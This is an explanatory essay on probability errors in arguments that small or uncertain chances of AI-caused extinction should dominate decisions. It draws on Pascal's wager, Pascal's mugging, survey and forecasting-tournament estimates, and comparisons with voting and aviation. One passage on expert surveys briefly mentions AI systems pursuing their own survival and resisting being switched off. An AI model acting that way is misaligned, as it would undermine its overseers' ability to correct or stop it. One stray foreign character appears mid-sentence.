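# Probability errors in arguments that an unlikely AI scenario should dominate decisions

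## What is the argument, and where can a probability go wrong in it?

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause human extinction, but their estimates of the probability differ by factors of thousands or more. According to one kind of argument, this disagreement is unimportant, because extinction would be so great a loss that even a very small chance of it, or a chance that nobody can estimate well, should outweigh every ordinary concern. Blaise Pascal used the same kind of argument in the seventeenth century to recommend belief in God, and later writers applied it to nuclear war and to research on DNA. Whether such an argument succeeds depends largely on where its probabilities come from and what exactly they are probabilities of.

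### Credence and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the stock example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker's credence in rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, because it keeps the walker dry but is a nuisance to carry. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should therefore take the umbrella, which has the higher expected value of 5.

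The sizes of the values matter as well as their order. Suppose the same walker minds getting wet less, and scores the three outcomes 8 (dry without the umbrella), 4 (dry with the umbrella) and 2 (wet). The ranking and the chance of rain are unchanged, but leaving the umbrella behind now has an expected value of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it.

The probabilities in the theory can be credences, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. A weather forecaster can check forecasts against thousands of past days. There is no such record for human extinction, so the probabilities in the AI debate are credences, and one can always ask how much evidence supports them.

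### The argument set out

In its general form the argument runs as follows.

1. The catastrophic scenario has some probability above zero.
2. The stakes are vast: the world would be enormously worse if the scenario came about.
3. Some action open to us would lower the probability of the scenario, if only a little.
4. That reduction, multiplied by the stakes, exceeds the expected value of any rival use of the same effort.
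5. Therefore the action should come first.

The fourth premise amounts to (*p* − *q*) × *V* > *R*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe without the action, *q* is its probability with the action, *V* is the stakes and *R* is the expected value of the best rival use of the effort. The argument is attractive because a large enough *V* makes the inequality true, however small the difference between *p* and *q* and however large *R* is. An advocate who can point to such a *V* therefore seems not to need to know *p*.

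*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, objects that people will accept nearly any sacrifice once extinction is included in the calculation, and that how bad an outcome would be is poor evidence of how likely it is. Both points are fair, but the commentary's claim that probability "should be doing the work" goes too far if it means probability alone. A one per cent chance of a fatal crash calls for more care than a one per cent chance of a scratched bumper.

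### Eight million expected lives

Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician who had just joined the advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, gives a short version of the argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He reasons that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the work is surely worth doing, since the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

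About 8.3 billion people are alive, and 0.001 × 8.3 billion is 8.3 million. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, not a prediction that about eight million people will be saved. On the most natural reading, the mathematicians' work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

The argument makes several assumptions, including one about what "by 0.1%" means. Eight million is the right answer only if the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. If the work instead removes a thousandth of the existing risk, the answer depends on how large that risk is, and people disagree enormously about that. Gowers mentions 30% within five years as a figure that is not extreme in some circles. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares a claim of more than 10% with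 an estimate of 0.38% by the end of the century, which comes from a study of superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-range questions) and other experts. A commenter on *ai might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the risk of human extinction from any cause over the next ten years at about one in ten million. These figures cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable, but they show how much the answer can change depending on what "by 0.1%" means.

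| Credence in extinction | Expected lives saved if the work removes a thousandth of the risk | Share of the risk that a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 2.5 million | a third of one per cent |
| 10% | about 830,000 | one per cent |
| 0.38% | about 32,000 | about a quarter |
| 0.00001% | fewer than one | impossible: the cut exceeds the risk |

So the third premise of the argument depends on the first. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is a modest goal for someone who starts at 30%, but for someone who starts at 0.38% it means removing about a quarter of the risk, which is a lot to expect of a new institute. The forum commenter cannot accept the supposition of such a cut at all.

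The calculation gives the value of a 0.1-point reduction in risk if mathematicians can achieve one, but it includes no evidence that they can. It also assumes that their work would not raise the risk, for instance by helping to make more capable systems. It counts only people now alive, and it treats them as safe if AI does not kill them, although another disaster might.

Finally, the calculation doesn't compare the work with alternatives. Gowers concludes that the work is worth doing, but not that it should come first. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term. By the same arithmetic, a mathematician with a talent for lobbying might therefore do more good by working on a treaty than by proving theorems. To show that the work should come first, one would have to do the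 same calculation for the treaty, malaria nets and pandemic preparedness, and compare the results. None of this makes the example a bad one, since the post is openly tentative and Gowers says he isn't trying to persuade readers of a particular view of the risk. But a reader who remembers only "eight million lives" will miss that the calculation's most important input was a supposition.

### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

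Pascal, a mathematician with a professional interest in gambling, left the original of this reasoning in the notes published as the *Pensées*. He did not try to prove that God exists. He asked how a sensible person should bet. In the modern reconstruction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* lays out, you either wager for God or against. If God exists and you wagered for, the reward is infinite. Every other outcome has some finite value. Let *p* be your credence that God exists, and *f* the finite value of having wagered for a God who does not. The expected value of wagering for God is then

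*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f* = ∞,

whatever *p* may be, so long as it is above zero. Wagering against God has a finite expected value, and so it loses.

The infinite reward that makes Pascal's wager forceful also causes many of its problems. Denis Diderot pointed out in the eighteenth century that an imam could argue the same way. If several gods each promise an infinite reward only to their own followers, following any of them has the same expected value. Wagering for God only if a coin lands heads is also as good a bet as outright faith, because half of infinity is still infinity. So is any plan that leaves some chance, however small, that you will end up a believer, even if the plan is to ignore the question. If every act has infinite expected value, the calculation can't help you choose. This problem also affects arguments that assign an infinite loss to an AI catastrophe. Hájek and Jackson,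 in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, cite one by the philosopher Derek Leben, which holds that a chance of infinite loss outweighs the benefits of pursuing AI.

An advocate can avoid these problems by replacing the infinite reward with a finite one, and Hájek and Jackson explain why the argument loses little as a result. The wager has a finite number of potential readers, so among those whose credence in God is above zero, someone has the lowest. A finite reward large enough to persuade that person will also persuade everyone else in that group.

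Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about very large but finite stakes. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In a notation devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) with that many layers. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger again.

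The notation matters because it is so short. One formal way to choose a prior (the probability of a claim before the evidence in question comes in) is to give a hypothesis less credence the longer the computer program needed to state it. A few extra symbols barely lengthen the program but enlarge the threat enormously, so the stakes can grow much faster than the credence shrinks. Diderot's reply also doesn't settle the matter as easily here. Infinite rewards are all the same size, so one may argue that they cancel. With finite stakes, any slight imbalance between the probability that paying saves those lives and the probability that it causes their loss would still outweigh everything else in the sum. Yudkowsky says he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but he worried that a machine built to follow the rule exactly would not have that doubt.

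*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the puzzle into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a larger sum tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that the man would return ten times the money. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, and Pascal sensibly replies that the larger repayment is much less likely. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how probable it is that he has them and would use them to keep *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. After hearing this, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Multiplying the offer by his credence gives Pascal an expected 100 happy days, or 99 after subtracting the day he gives up. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the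 wallet.

Early in the conversation, Pascal lowers his credence as the promise grows. Later, he commits himself to a single credence for promises of every size before he has heard the size, and the mugger can then reach any expected value he likes by promising enough. Much the same can happen without a mugger, when somebody settles on "one in a million, to be cautious" for a vaguely described scenario and only afterwards asks how much might be at stake.

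The puzzle also works without magic. In Balfour's (2021) sequel, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the stranger asks for a pint in a pub and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the general view that a large enough prize can make up for any probability, however small. The mugging does not refute the argument about AI, but anyone who accepts that argument and would still keep the wallet needs to explain how the two cases differ.

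### Where error can enter

Objections to the wager can be grouped by the premise they attack, and possible errors in the AI argument can be grouped similarly. They can occur in five places: the probability of the scenario, the probability of making the difference, the size of the stakes, the rival scenarios left out, and the rule that combines all of these into a verdict.

A probability of the scenario needs a definite event and a date, and public discussion often omits one or the other. The Irish Times reports that a "whistleblower" at the AI company Anthropic forecast a probability of more than 10% by 2030. The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* reports a figure above 10% for the next ten years from a different Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger. The first claim is stronger because its deadline is earlier. Sceptics can make mistakes too. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told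 readers of The Irish Times that predictions are all over the place "because we are clueless". She may be right, but cluelessness doesn't justify a credence near zero any more than it justifies one near a half.

The probability of making the difference is the chance that a particular action prevents the catastrophe. In the notation above, this is *p* − *q*, and it is the能 quantity to compare with *R*, rather than *p* alone. If a disaster has a probability of 50% and nobody can change that, it adds nothing to the case for acting. The scenario's probability does limit how much an action can achieve, since no action can remove more risk than there is. Advocates confuse the two probabilities when they quote a high figure for the scenario as if it measured the value of their own project. Likewise, a critic who shows that a project is futile has not shown anything about how dangerous AI is.

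As the umbrella example showed, changing the values can reverse a decision even if every probability stays the same. The values assigned to extinction can vary much more. Gowers counts the people alive today. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who also count the generations that extinction would prevent, reach totals many orders of magnitude higher, but they have to assume a lot about the future.

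A decision table can also be incomplete. It may lack a row for an alternative use of the effort, or a column for a possible state of the world. Diderot's imam is an example of a missing column. So is the possibility, which Hájek and Jackson raise, that the mugger will give you many days of misery if you hand over the wallet. For AI, the missing column might be one where a safety measure backfires, or where delay leads to deaths that the technology would have prevented. Anyone who multiplies a tiny probability by a vast stake in one column, and leaves out an equally speculative column, will get a large number whose sign means very little.

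The last part of the argument is its decision rule, which is to maximise expected value. This is the prevailing theory of rational choice, but it has serious rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on those rivals, also titled *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges to the rule: infinite or unbounded value, goods that no common scale can measure, probabilities too vague for a single number, and aversion to risk. At least three of these bear directly on extinction. A person could therefore accept every figure in an argument of this kind and still reject its conclusion. However, any replacement rule must also handle everyday decisions, such as whether to buy insurance or carry an umbrella.

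Since the argument multiplies its inputs, it multiplies their errors too. Suppose an advocate overstates the scenario's probability, the share of that probability the action would remove, and the stakes by a factor of ten each. The product is then a thousand times too large. Each error might go unnoticed, because honest estimates in this field differ by far more than a factor of ten. Understating all three inputs by the same amount would make the product a thousand times too small.

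### The argument that catastrophe is fairly likely

Much of the public alarm of 2026 rests on claims that catastrophe is fairly likely, not on tiny probabilities. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he spoke of "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future" (quoted in LaBossiere 2026, *Will AI Kill Us All?*). Hubinger's figure was above 10%. If these claims are true, the case for doing something doesn't require stakes in the quadrillions or a special theory of rational choice. A 10% chance that everyone alive will die amounts to some 830 million expected deaths, and people take precautions against much smaller risks than one in ten. *ai might kill everyone* reports a credence of a few per cent before urging readers to do more, and that figure still belongs with this argument.

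Both sides confuse arguments that rely on a substantial probability with arguments that rely on a tiny one. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a reference page on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, criticizes people for applying the label "mugging" to any case with high stakes, whatever its probability. The criticism is fair, because arguing that it is absurd to act on a chance of one in 10 quadrillion doesn't answer someone who says 10%. The critic has to show that 10% is wrong. Advocates make the opposite mistake. When challenged on the 10%, they may fall back on saying that even a chance of one in a million would be enough, given what is at stake. This is a different argument. The evidence that made 10% look reasonable no longer supports the conclusion, which now depends almost entirely on the size of the stakes.

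The separation is also less clear for an individual than for a government or for humanity as a whole. A donor may believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that a $50 gift has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it. The donor's chance of making the difference is then tiny, even though the scenario itself has a substantial probability. The EA Forum page compares work on such risks to voting, where a single ballot very rarely decides an election but few people think the voter is the victim of a mugging. The comparison is good but limited. A voter's chance is small because many people share in the result, and past elections allow a rough estimate of it. Nobody has a comparable record for donations to AI safety.

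## How small must a probability be before the argument becomes suspect?

Critics of AI safety work often call it a Pascal's mugging. They mean that its supporters let the size of a threat make up for the lack of good reasons to believe in it, as Pascal does in the thought experiment when he gives away his wallet. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, the programmer Bram Cohen imagines a mugger who claims to be an alien. Cohen argues that if people paid everyone who told such a story, con artists would end up with all the planet's resources and productivity would collapse. He would therefore tell the mugger that he is willing in principle to help an alien in need, but has to keep his money for a real one and would like some evidence.

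This is a good answer to the mugger, but it applies less well to the people Cohen has in mind. By his own account, they think AI will "inevitably" bring about armageddon, so they aren't relying on a tiny probability. They may be wrong, and Cohen may fairly ask them for evidence too.

### High stakes and low probabilities

Yudkowsky, who named the mugging, complained about this confusion in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). He recalls remarking that if humanity could have an infinite future, losing it would outweigh every finite mistake. A companion asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky had often heard the same response to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them. In his account, the listener notices a large payoff, infers that the argument would work even if the probability were tiny, concludes that the probability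 *is* tiny, and stops thinking about it.

High stakes alone don't show that an outcome is unlikely. Sometimes there is a reason to infer a tiny probability from a large payoff, as when Pascal, in Bostrom's dialogue, doubts that the mugger even has 20,000 livres. According to Yudkowsky, Pascal's original wager fails because the particular God it assumes is extremely improbable, and because equally improbable rival gods, like that of Diderot's imam, would punish the act it recommends.

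One reader disagreed with this in the rerun of *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, arguing that the high payoff is the problem because it overwhelms any calculation that sets no upper limit on value. The reader has a point, since a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a small prize raises no such problem. A mugging needs both a huge stake and a tiny probability, so a critic of AI safety who points to the stakes must still show that the probability is tiny.

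In a later essay, *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky also rejects "multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts" in his own side's arguments about existential risk. He thinks advocates don't need to do this, because if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, another should have a better one. He adds that people who organise their lives around a 1 in 10,000 chance of some enormous reward will almost certainly fail.

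The same essay warns sceptics against inventing small numbers. When the physicist Leo Szilard tried to interest Enrico Fermi in the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, Fermi called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant. Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky thinks that the known physics already made ten per cent too low, and suspects that Fermi would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, if he had foreseen the reply. This is speculation about Fermi, as Yudkowsky partly concedes. But if people agree to ignore anything below a certain probability, a sceptic can easily end a conversation by naming a lower number.

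### From insurance to the Seventh Dimension

Gregory Lewis, who works on catastrophic risks, had heard people worry that working on a risk of 1 in 1,000, or even slightly below 1 per cent, would mean falling for Pascal's wager. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2023), he replies that people routinely prevent, mitigate or insure against dangers with probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that we usually consider this prudent.

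His main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours. Airliners can fly on the remaining engine, pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they plan for one during take-off. Any single precaution prevents very little, since a pilot who skips this planning will probably be fine. Yet few people think a pilot who prepares carefully has fallen for a trick. Across the industry, the airline association IATA (2026) counted one accident for every 759,646 flights in 2025, and Cyprus Mail's *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (2026) reports that eight flights out of 38.7 million had fatal accidents.

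The chance of casting the deciding vote in an American presidential election is generally smaller. A week before the 2008 election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated it in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* by multiplying the probability that a voter's state would be needed to win by the probability of a tie in that state if it was needed. In *Chance vote will decide election*, Gelman (2016) gave higher figures for the closest states in the 2016 election.

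| Probability | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Bostrom's mugger returns ten times the money | Bostrom |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | Dangers that people commonly insure or guard against | Lewis |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An engine fails on a typical flight | Lewis |
| 1 in 759,646 | A flight has an accident (2025) | IATA |
| 1 in a million | One vote decides the presidency, most favourable state (2016) | Gelman |
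| 1 in 4.8 million | A flight has a fatal accident (2025) | Cyprus Mail |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | A "planet killer" asteroid hits Earth in a given century | Lewis |
| 1 in 10 million | One vote decides the presidency, most favourable states (2008) | Gelman and colleagues |
| 1 in 60 million | The same for an average voter (2008) | Gelman and colleagues |
| 1 in a quadrillion | Bostrom's mugger has magic powers from the "Seventh Dimension" | Bostrom |
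| 1 in 10 quadrillion | He has them and will keep any promise he makes | Bostrom |

The average American vote is more than a hundred million times more likely to matter than the mugger is to keep his promise. Lewis doesn't claim to know where in that gap ordinary reasoning stops working. He treats one in a million as safe and one in ten billion as reasonably Pascalian, and he allows that we may need different rules at 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>. He also accepts that some everyday precautions may be excessive. Customers usually pay more for insurance than they can expect to get back, for example. But he says a precaution is excessive when its costs exceed its expected benefits, and one has to do the calculation to find out whether they do.

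How small a probability is also depends on how one divides up an activity. Lewis roughly estimates that crossing a road without looking carries an 8-in-a-million risk of serious injury. Someone who did this once a day for sixty years would face a risk of about one in six, so it would be foolish to dismiss looking as a waste of effort because the risk of a single crossing is small.

These examples support the argument about AI less than they first appear to, because most of them come with records, such as counts of flights and crashes. A probability of one in a million can be a good reason to act when it comes from such records and a poor one when somebody has made it up, so Lewis's argument doesn't remove the need for the evidence Cohen requests.

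### The chance of making the difference

Supporters of AI safety work usually answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that P(doom), their credence in an AI catastrophe, is far above one in a million. The philosopher Elliott Thornley shows why this answer isn't enough in an April 2026 LessWrong post, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*.

Thornley asks us to imagine that God will flip a coin at the end of time. Heads sends everyone to heaven and tails sends everyone to hell. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think the probability that this would work is one in a "bajillion", but the stranger points out that the coin will settle the fate of ten bajillion people. When you say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%.

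Nobody should find that convincing, because handing over the wallet would barely change the 50% probability. Similarly, an AI catastrophe can be very probable even though a particular person has almost no chance of preventing it.

Suppose that the risk of extinction from AI is 10%, and that one person's career in AI safety would lower it by 50 in a million, to 9.995%. If the career never makes matters worse, there is a 90% chance that humanity survives whatever this person does, a 9.995% chance that it dies out regardless, and a 0.005% chance, or 1 in 20,000, that the career prevents extinction. That last chance would be the same if the risk were 50% and the career still lowered it by 50 in a million.

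A chance of 1 in 20,000 is about 38 times the chance of an accident on a flight, so it is not Pascalian by Lewis's standard. With 8.3 billion people alive, the career saves 415,000 lives in expectation. But the chance is also only half the 1 in 10,000 that Yudkowsky considers hopeless as a life plan. Which view is right depends partly on whether anyone has grounds for the 1 in 20,000 figure.

A figure close to it comes from *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a "microdoom" is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Its author supposes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and that each new worker adds less than the one before, along a logarithmic curve. One more career then averts 49 microdooms. The formula

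20% × ln(*n*) / ln(100,000)

reproduces this result if *n*, the present workforce, is 350, which is the number that the author uses in two alternative models. But on that curve, the first 350 people have already lowered the risk by about ten percentage points, which is a great deal to assume about a small field.

The result is also sensitive to the inputs. With a more recent estimate of about 1,100 people in the field, the formula gives 16 microdooms. If the total risk is 10%, even an ideal workforce can remove at most 10 percentage points, not 20, which lowers the result to eight. The author calls the models "extremely naive", and the two alternatives give results ranging from 10 microdooms to an average of 286.

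That recent count comes from *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 post by a university student who was choosing a career and tried to keep every assumption modest. The student valued one safety career at $13.6 million in donations to effective charities, or 3,400 lives at the post's price of $4,000 per life. The student assumed that about 90 billion people were at stake, including future generations, which implies a chance of roughly one in 26 million that the career would make the difference. A member of a forecasting group cited in the post later pointed out that the student had given the group's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe as 0.75% instead of 25%. Correcting this raises the chance to about one in 800,000. Commenters also pointed out that the calculation left out the possibility that safety research might increase the danger, for instance by making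 AI easier to commercialise.

Thornley thinks that an individual's chance is high enough. The post suggests that most readers are at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. That may well show that the chance is better than one in a bajillion, but it doesn't show that it is better than one in a billion, because having a distant connection to a president is very different from changing what the president does.

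### Votes and cancer research

Defenders of AI safety work often compare it to voting, which can be worthwhile for a good mathematical reason despite the tiny chance of deciding the result. That reason may or may not apply to AI safety work.

Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, presents a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord of a lower bound on the chance of a tied election. Let *n* be the number of voters and *u* the underdog's probability of winning. Ord assumes that the probabilities of the possible vote shares form a single hump. If the hump peaks on the favourite's side of 50%, the curve only falls from 50% into the underdog's half. Its height at 50% is therefore at least its average height over that half, which is 2*u*. One vote covers about 1/*n* of the range, so the chance of a tie is at least about 2*u*/*n*.

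With ten million voters and an underdog who has a 25% chance of winning, the bound on the chance of casting the decisive vote is one in 20 million. If the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of the ten million, or $1 billion in total, a vote is worth $50 to the electorate in expectation. Doubling the electorate halves the chance of being decisive and doubles the total benefit, so the expected value is still $50. The bound is of little help when the result is almost certain beforehand. Gelman notes that the chance of a tie in California is far below one in 20 million.

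A tiny probability is no objection to voting, because the large population that makes the probability small also makes the benefit large. In AI safety, the probability and the benefit need not be linked in this way. We can't infer a researcher's chance of preventing a catastrophe from the number of people it would kill, because that chance depends on whether the research works and whether anyone uses it.

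Voting also takes far less time than a career, perhaps one hour compared with about 80,000. If we spread a 1 in 20,000 chance evenly over those 80,000 hours, each hour has a 1 in 1.6 billion chance of making the difference, compared with 1 in 10 million for the hour a New Mexico voter spent in 2008. The career may still be the better use of time, since extinction is worse than a bad president. But we can't infer much about how to spend our working lives from how readily we accept voting.

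Cancer research is a closer comparison, because it also takes whole careers and most researchers will never find a cure. But a cancer researcher can succeed in part, since a treatment that gives patients another six months is worth having and a trial can measure the gain. Someone who works only to prevent extinction may retire without learning whether the work mattered. Safety research can also have smaller benefits, such as more reliable software, but people don't count these when they multiply a small probability by eight billion lives.

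### Groups, governments and small contributions

The chance of making the difference also depends on who is acting. By Gowers's supposed figure, mathematicians as a group have a one in 1,000 chance. If a thousand mathematicians shared the credit equally, each would have a one in a million chance. A government that could reduce the risk from 10% to 9% would have a one in 100 chance, and governments spend money on measures that are much less likely to make a difference.

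This explains some of the misunderstanding between the two sides. People who answer the charge with "but P(doom) is high" are usually discussing what a country, or humanity, should do. They assume that if the danger is large, a determined society could do something substantial about it. That is plausible for the United States, though less so for a small country whose rivals would carry on regardless. It can't be assumed for a single researcher, so an argument that works for a government doesn't automatically apply to a student choosing a career.

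A group's effect comes entirely from its members, so if everyone refuses to help because their own chance of making a difference is tiny, the group achieves nothing. But we can't calculate the group's effect by multiplying one person's contribution by the number of members. If each career lowered a 10% risk by 50 in a million, 2,000 careers would eliminate it, and 10,000 would remove five times as much risk as there is. Later careers must therefore reduce the risk by less. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, another attempt at the calculation, makes the related point that dividing the field's chance of success by its size doesn't give the value of an extra researcher. A field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of a field of 1,000, so an extra researcher adds less than the average.

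Voters face the same choice between the individual and the collective calculation. One reader of Gelman's post argued that voting must be rational, because the outcome would be worse if all rational people stayed at home. Gelman replied that his calculation concerns a particular voter in a particular election. Both calculations are legitimate, but they suit different decisions. A foundation that can hire a thousand researchers should estimate what all of them would achieve together, while a researcher who can't influence the other 999 should estimate what one more would add.

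Yudkowsky's test concerns the probability that the whole effort succeeds. In a clarification to *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he says that an extra dollar for a large project can raise the probability of success only slightly, and that this is not Pascal's wager. It would be one only if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny probability. Thornley's test concerns the individual's chance of bringing about the good outcome. The two tests agree about the stranger in the alley, since reaching heaven there depends on powers that he almost certainly lacks. They can disagree about small donors, because a project can have a good chance of success even if one donation barely changes it.

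The $50 gift with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction looks like a mugging by Thornley's test. But the donor would get exactly that chance if $500 billion of such spending lowered the risk by one percentage point, which works out to about $6,000 per life saved. *Microdooms* puts the cost of saving a life through the best global health charities at roughly $5,000. If the claim about the $500 billion is sound, the donor is getting fairly ordinary value for money, and the probability is tiny only because the gift is small. Yudkowsky's test gives the better answer here.

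The charge of Pascal's mugging is therefore fair when the chance of success stays tiny however many people join in. It applies to an inventor who cites a 10% risk of extinction to raise money for a device that almost certainly can't work, even if the 10% is right. It doesn't apply to a government considering a treaty with a real prospect of slowing dangerous development, or to a donor who pays for a small share of a programme that would probably help. The choice of a career is the hardest case, because one person makes the whole sacrifice and estimates of the chance of making the difference run from one in a few thousand to one in 26 million. At the upper end, it resembles other long shots that people take for a good cause. At the lower end, a whole working life offers about the same chance of making the difference as one vote in a presidential election.

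## Where do probabilities of AI catastrophe come from, and how reliable are they?

Any estimate of the chance of making the difference depends on an estimate of the danger. For an AI catastrophe, that estimate is always somebody's credence. Researchers have gathered these by surveying people who work on AI, running tournaments for forecasters and, in November 2026, questioning AI systems. The answers range from practically zero to near certainty, and much of the variation comes from who is asked and how the question is worded.

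### What AI researchers answered

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest survey of this kind. They wrote to people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those who received the invitation. They asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. They asked a second group for the probability of this happening within the next 100 years, and the median was also 5%. They asked a third group for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause this outcome, and the median was 10%.

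These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction through AI advances of any kind. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a higher mean probability (19.4%) than those asked about AI advances in general (16.2%). No individual contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. But as a group, these researchers apparently found the danger more probable when the question described how it would come about.

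The question's wording also covers outcomes in which humanity survives in permanent subjection to machines, so 5% is not the researchers' probability that everyone will die. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16% because a minority gave very high answers, so an advocate who quotes 16% and a sceptic who quotes 5% are both citing the survey correctly.

The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges these weaknesses. It notes that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting, and gives an example. When respondents were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. When they were asked about every *occupation*, it reached 50% in 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close.

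The low response rate is less worrying than it may seem. People who fear AI might be more willing to answer a survey about it, but the invitations described the subject only vaguely and offered every participant $50. The researchers also looked for signs that the sample was skewed and found nothing large.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement. Of 1,090 people who received the questionnaire, 111 replied. They fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a tool that people can always switch off and those who see it as an agent that may resist. Those who worried least also knew least about safety research. Only 21% of the sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as their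 own survival. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic ideas better. But people also learn the vocabulary of AI safety because they already find the risks plausible, so the correlation doesn't show that knowledge causes concern.

### Forecasters who argued for months

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or existential risk in general. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants deliberated in four stages over four months, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

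The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among general experts. Unlike the survey question, this one has a date and leaves out disempowerment, so the AI experts' 3% and the survey's 5% are not directly comparable.

Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals for these medians: 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts. The intervals indicate how much each median might have changed if the organisers had recruited other people of the same kind, not how far the whole group may be from the truth.

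Opinions varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows that the AI experts' answers about extinction within the next few years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The groups also differed in background. By the organisers' count, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

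Few participants changed their minds during the tournament. In a later study, the institute asked a small number of sceptical and concerned forecasters to work together to find the sources of their disagreement. The two groups' median estimates differed by a factor of about 250. A project that would remove a fixed share of the risk is therefore worth about 250 times as much on the higher estimate as on the lower.

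Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, note that months of this collaboration brought little convergence, and their own work suggests a reason. They used language models to separate the arguments of guests on a popular podcast into premises. On existential risk, the guests rarely disagreed about present facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. If this is typical, more information about today's systems will settle less than one might hope, because most of the evidence that would resolve the disagreement does not exist yet.

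### How much depends on who answers

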